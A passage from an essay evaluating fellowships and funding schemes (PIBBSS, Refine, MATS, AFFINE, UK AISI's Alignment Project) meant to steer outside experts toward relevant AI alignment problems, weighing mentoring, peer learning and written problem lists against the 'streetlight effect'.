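The mentors' comments are warm but show little sign that anyone challenged a choice of problem. One mentor recalls that in most meetings the fellow described the week's findings and the mentor encouraged him to continue. The same mentor had been broadly excited about the overlap between neuroscience and interpretability, and the fellow turned this into several project ideas and picked one. The project may well have been excellent, but both of them had started from the tool rather than the problem. If a programme matches an expert with a mentor who already likes her field, neither is likely to ask whether that field has anything to offer.

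A few of the 2023 fellows had no mentor, and the organisers say this worked well. But they allowed it only for people who had shown they could work independently. These fellows might have done well under any arrangement, so we can't infer from their success whether mentors help the others.

Some interpretability researchers have borrowed singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how an idealised statistical learner generalises, in the hope that it also describes neural networks. In a project from that year, Guillaume Corlouer checked the theory's predictions against the training method that developers actually use, in models small enough to analyse. The two agreed in some cases but seemed to conflict when training got stuck. A mathematician deciding whether to spend five years on the theory needs to know this.

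As a fellow in 2024, Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, took up the same theory and extended some of its formulas. PIBBSS counts his move into an agenda that suits his interests and expertise as a success. That is reasonable, since a good fit isn't a fault in itself. But a good fit is also the first condition for the streetlight effect, so it can't show that he avoided streetlighting. Evidence that his project is relevant has to come from results like Corlouer's.

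The 2024 PIBBSS fellows spent three months in a London office shared with other AI safety researchers. Six of the eight mentors who rated the outcome gave it at least 7 out of 10, but they were rating work they had supervised. PIBBSS, since renamed PrincInt, reported that its fellows were more senior than before and that more of their research was ready for publication. PrincInt's *Connecting scientists* quotes former fellows who credit the organisation with their move into alignment, but someone who tried the field and went back to biology is unlikely to appear there.

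### Refine and the mentor's own assumptions

A mentor who challenges an expert's choice of problem may replace the expert's habits with her own. This worried Adam Shimi, who ran a three-month programme called Refine in 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argues that people who learn alignment from an established researcher also absorb that researcher's "ontological commitments", meaning basic assumptions about what the problem consists of, and then find it hard to explore a very different approach.

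Refine's five participants therefore had no assigned specialists, and Shimi mentored all of them as a generalist. The plan was for each participant to spend two weeks reading and debating, then ten weeks proposing ideas and discussing their assumptions and limits with him. If an idea led nowhere, the participant would write that up and start on another. Wentworth's Alice left the field with a good understanding of why her problem was hard, and at Refine she would have written it up.

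In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi scored the programme 0 out of 5 on its goal of producing researchers with their own, radically different agendas. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing approaches. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted more training first.

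The score measures the novelty of participants' work, not its relevance. A participant would have scored a point for inventing a useless agenda but zero for taking up the most important existing problem in alignment. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, although others were critical and some participants had already been working in alignment. Five established researchers, including Wentworth and Kosoy, had agreed to judge at least some of the output, but Shimi's account doesn't give their verdicts.

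Refine also wasn't a test of outside experts, because Conjecture had advertised it mainly to people already interested in effective altruism or AI safety. Shimi admits it could not have attracted a linguist or a sociologist. He later came to doubt the aim of training people to find new agendas, because it leaves them to answer the hardest question, which is what needs to be done to solve alignment.

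His worry about inherited assumptions deserves more weight than his score might suggest. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI safety researchers often share funders, offices and homes, which can let a few ideas dominate the field's priorities. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who study language processing complain that the new trainees keep rediscovering existing methods.

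An outside expert may know those older methods, but a forceful mentor could talk her out of using them. If she then works on the mentor's favourite problem, she isn't streetlighting by the three-condition test, because she didn't choose the problem to suit her own tools. But if the mentor is wrong, her effort is just as misdirected. She might find this out by spending an hour with a second researcher who expects AI to fail in a different way, which would take far less time than having a second mentor for the whole summer.

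### One mentor or thirty peers

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a much larger programme, matches each participant with a mentor in something like an apprenticeship. One commenter on Shimi's account noted that, at least until then, MATS had recruited almost entirely from communities already concerned with AI safety. MATS is therefore better evidence about mentoring than about established outsiders.

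In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them, or 46%, replied. According to MATS, 72% of respondents called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant portion of its value, and 82% said the same about their peers. The mentors who provided less value were generally short of time or less experienced. If all 72 respondents answered the question about mentorship, about 52 of them valued it highly. The share among all of the roughly 157 alumni could then be anywhere from 33% to 87%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply.

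The alumni were judging how much the programme helped them, and it could have helped them a great deal even if their research did nothing for safety. MATS also tracks what jobs alumni get, and openly lists a few whose work advances AI capabilities, including people at Anthropic who work on pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model most of its abilities. A programme that counted only jobs would record these alumni as successes.

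MATS has reviewers score participants' research plans. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, an unsigned analysis of the programme, examines whether these scores match mentors' evaluations and later publications. Neither comparison would show whether the plans were relevant, because a mentor may share the participant's mistake and journals publish irrelevant work too. If reviewers learned to predict publications, they could strengthen the selection for easy problems that Wentworth describes.

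One commenter on Wentworth's post thought nearly all junior researchers keep trying to publish papers for longer than they should. He had stopped and was much happier, and said he would have stopped sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress. He also thought one good paper was worth having, because it shows that a newcomer can do the work. A three-month programme can easily push people towards the first paper they can finish.

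The AFFINE seminar tried to remove the pressure to produce output by telling its thirty participants that nobody would judge them on it. The participants didn't believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers had more success when they said outright that they wanted ambitious theory, and nothing that anyone could make significant progress on in a month.

The participants learned mostly from each other. They used an app to list topics they could explain, and anyone could book a session. Mentors gave talks and individual advice, but the organisers think that there are too few good mentors and that close supervision discourages initiative. Peer teaching would help the control theorist if one of her peers had studied hidden aims, but if they were all control theorists, they would probably help her improve her stability proof instead.

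Participants gave AFFINE an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked how strongly they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on their model of the alignment problem. The organisers warn against focusing too much on these scores and prefer to cite how often people filled the whiteboards. Both measures could be high even if the thirty participants had changed their minds for the worse. Outsiders also have little work to examine, because AFFINE didn't ask participants to produce any.

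MATS has more mentors per participant than it used to. In the winter of 2023–24 it had 20 mentors for 63 participants, and each programme now has about 100 mentors for 120 participants. But *MATS fellow selection* (2026), another unsigned analysis, reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026. For every person accepted, about 17 had to look for a mentor elsewhere.

### Problems with the relevance worked out beforehand

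A written list of good problems could spread scarce expertise much further, because hundreds of outsiders can read it. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is trying this. AISI starts with a proposed method, such as debate, and sketches the full argument that an AI system trained this way would be safe. It then looks for gaps in the argument that it can turn into well-defined problems for existing fields, and pays experts from those fields to work on them. The team says that without this approach, researchers are drawn towards problems that are "theoretically appealing or empirically tractable", because it is hard to tell which problems are critical.

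Biased human judges are one such gap in the argument for debate. The team proposes to assume that people give wrong answers to some small, unknown share of the questions a debate might put to them. A theorist then has to design a protocol that detects when those errors could reverse the result and, in that case, reports that it is uncertain. A complexity theorist can work on this problem, which still reflects the original worry about biased judges. One reader doubted that the approach would extend to the largest questions, because some ideas may be too big to define before applying them. The reader also didn't expect debate to work, but thought many of the problems would be useful anyway.

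Another example comes from UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a list of problems for economists. It cites Gabriel Carroll's 2015 theorem that, roughly, an employer who doesn't know everything a worker could do should pay him a fixed share of what he produces. Suppose the share is half, and the employer knows of one project that would bring in 100 and cost the worker 10 in effort. That project would leave the worker with 40. He will choose an unknown alternative only if it leaves him with at least 40, so it must bring in at least 80 on average. The employer's half is therefore at least 40 on average.

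The theorem assumes that the worker can't do the employer severe harm. Suppose one of the unknown alternatives takes no effort and brings in 100 nine times out of ten, but loses 10,000 the tenth time. If the worker doesn't share in losses, he expects 45 and prefers this alternative, while the employer expects to lose 955. UK AISI asks economists what the best arrangement would be when such actions are possible. Without UK AISI's list, an economist might keep the assumption, because the theorem depends on it, and overlook the danger.

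UK AISI funds this kind of work through the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants sharpen their theory of change, and chose 60, with £27 million available in total. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each shortlisted applicant would spend four weeks with a "research sponsor", and a panel independent of the sponsors would then assess the proposal. This independence is useful because a sponsor who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it to succeed.

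The guidance lists relevance first among its five criteria, but a proposal is relevant if it fits the fund's objectives and clearly addresses a gap. Applicants don't have to estimate how much risk a solution would remove. The other criteria include a realistic timetable, tangible outputs and a team with a good track record, and the fund pays most grants monthly against milestones. Public funders have good reasons to ask for these things, but an applicant who wanted two years to think about the hard version of ELK would do badly on nearly all of the other criteria.

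The Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli received one of the grants. Silverstein had already helped to develop an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network during training) whose results should follow a known probability distribution. They hope this will make it easier to steer training towards aligned solutions. The project fits Silverstein's tools. If it succeeded, developers would know how likely each kind of solution was, but they would still need a way to tell an aligned solution from one that conceals its aims. The physicists rightly plan to examine whether predictability gives them any practical control. A good sponsor would want that test done before years of work on the optimiser.

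A list of problems can also lead outside experts to miss important ones. UK AISI organises its list by discipline and suggests that readers go directly to their own areas, so an economist may never see a more important problem that she could have learned to work on. The list also covers some areas in much more detail than others. The team warns that this mostly reflects what it and its collaborators have studied, especially debate, rather than what matters most, but outsiders will still find it easier to start in the more detailed areas.

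UK AISI considers it an advantage that people can understand most of its problems about debate without knowing the whole argument for debate. This lets many experts work in parallel. But an expert who doesn't know why a problem includes a certain condition may drop that condition when it gets in the way of a proof. The fund addresses this by offering grantees an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with throughout the project, so in practice the fund supplements mentoring instead of replacing it.

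The grants are too recent to have produced much evidence. UK AISI had planned to take new applications in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### A separate community for physicists

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth proposes that if many physicists moved into alignment, they should form a mostly separate community that rewards progress on the hard problems, because he thinks the existing field would reward them for other things. He gives the ILIAD conference as an example and suggests that more dedicated venues could help such a community form faster.

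Separation could have an advantage. In Hoelzemann and colleagues' game, players who could see one fairly good option stopped looking for a better one. Physicists who didn't know which lines of alignment research were popular might search more widely. But each would arrive with a favourite method, and many would share the same few. The physicist who studies abrupt changes in training would find plenty of colleagues who could improve her calculation, but she would be less likely to meet someone who asks whether her work still addresses concealed aims.

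Another commenter on Wentworth's post thought that physicists need to work with other people for this reason. He joked that they might otherwise solve alignment by 2178, with 139 caveats. A community of physicists could guard against this by inviting critics to attack its assumptions without letting them set its agenda. The phrase "mostly separate" allows for that, but Wentworth doesn't describe how it would work.

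In practice, the boundary is already blurred. PrincInt and Iliad, the group behind the conference, advertised a joint research residency for June 2026. Iliad then turned it into two new programmes. If they keep bringing together physicists, biologists and alignment theorists, they will be testing something closer to a mixed community.

### Which features have evidence behind them?

Knowing machine learning is one of the better-supported ways to keep outside experts on relevant problems, at least for those who want to work on real AI systems. The organisers of PIBBSS had no obvious reason to want this result, since they run a fellowship for people from other fields and it meant their own teaching was inadequate. But the evidence comes from only about five fellows, and those who had learned machine learning beforehand may have been more committed to begin with.

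There is weaker evidence that mentors need time and experience, and that peers matter about as much as mentors. Both findings come from MATS alumni, most of whom weren't established experts. They suggest that a programme shouldn't assign each mentor too many people, but they don't show whether those mentors improved anyone's choice of problem.

The evidence for critical mentorship comes mostly from organisers who wished they had done more of it. Shimi concluded that Refine should have started by pointing out as many flaws as possible in participants' models of alignment. AFFINE plans to introduce the hard problems at the outset next time, run workshops on the builder–breaker game and give individual participants a regular mentor to contact. Both came to this view after trying to limit mentors' influence. Their conclusions aren't fully independent, because both programmes belong to the same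 small field. Linda Linsefors was one of Refine's five participants and later a mentor at AFFINE.

The only support for written theories of change is the organisers' approval, and nobody has reported results for research sponsors or independent panels. These features require little compared with a summer of a good mentor's time, so programmes can reasonably use them before there is evidence that they work. They will work only if somebody is willing to tell a distinguished physicist that her problem doesn't matter. A mentor who hopes to collaborate with her, or a programme that wants her name on its website, has a reason not to tell her.
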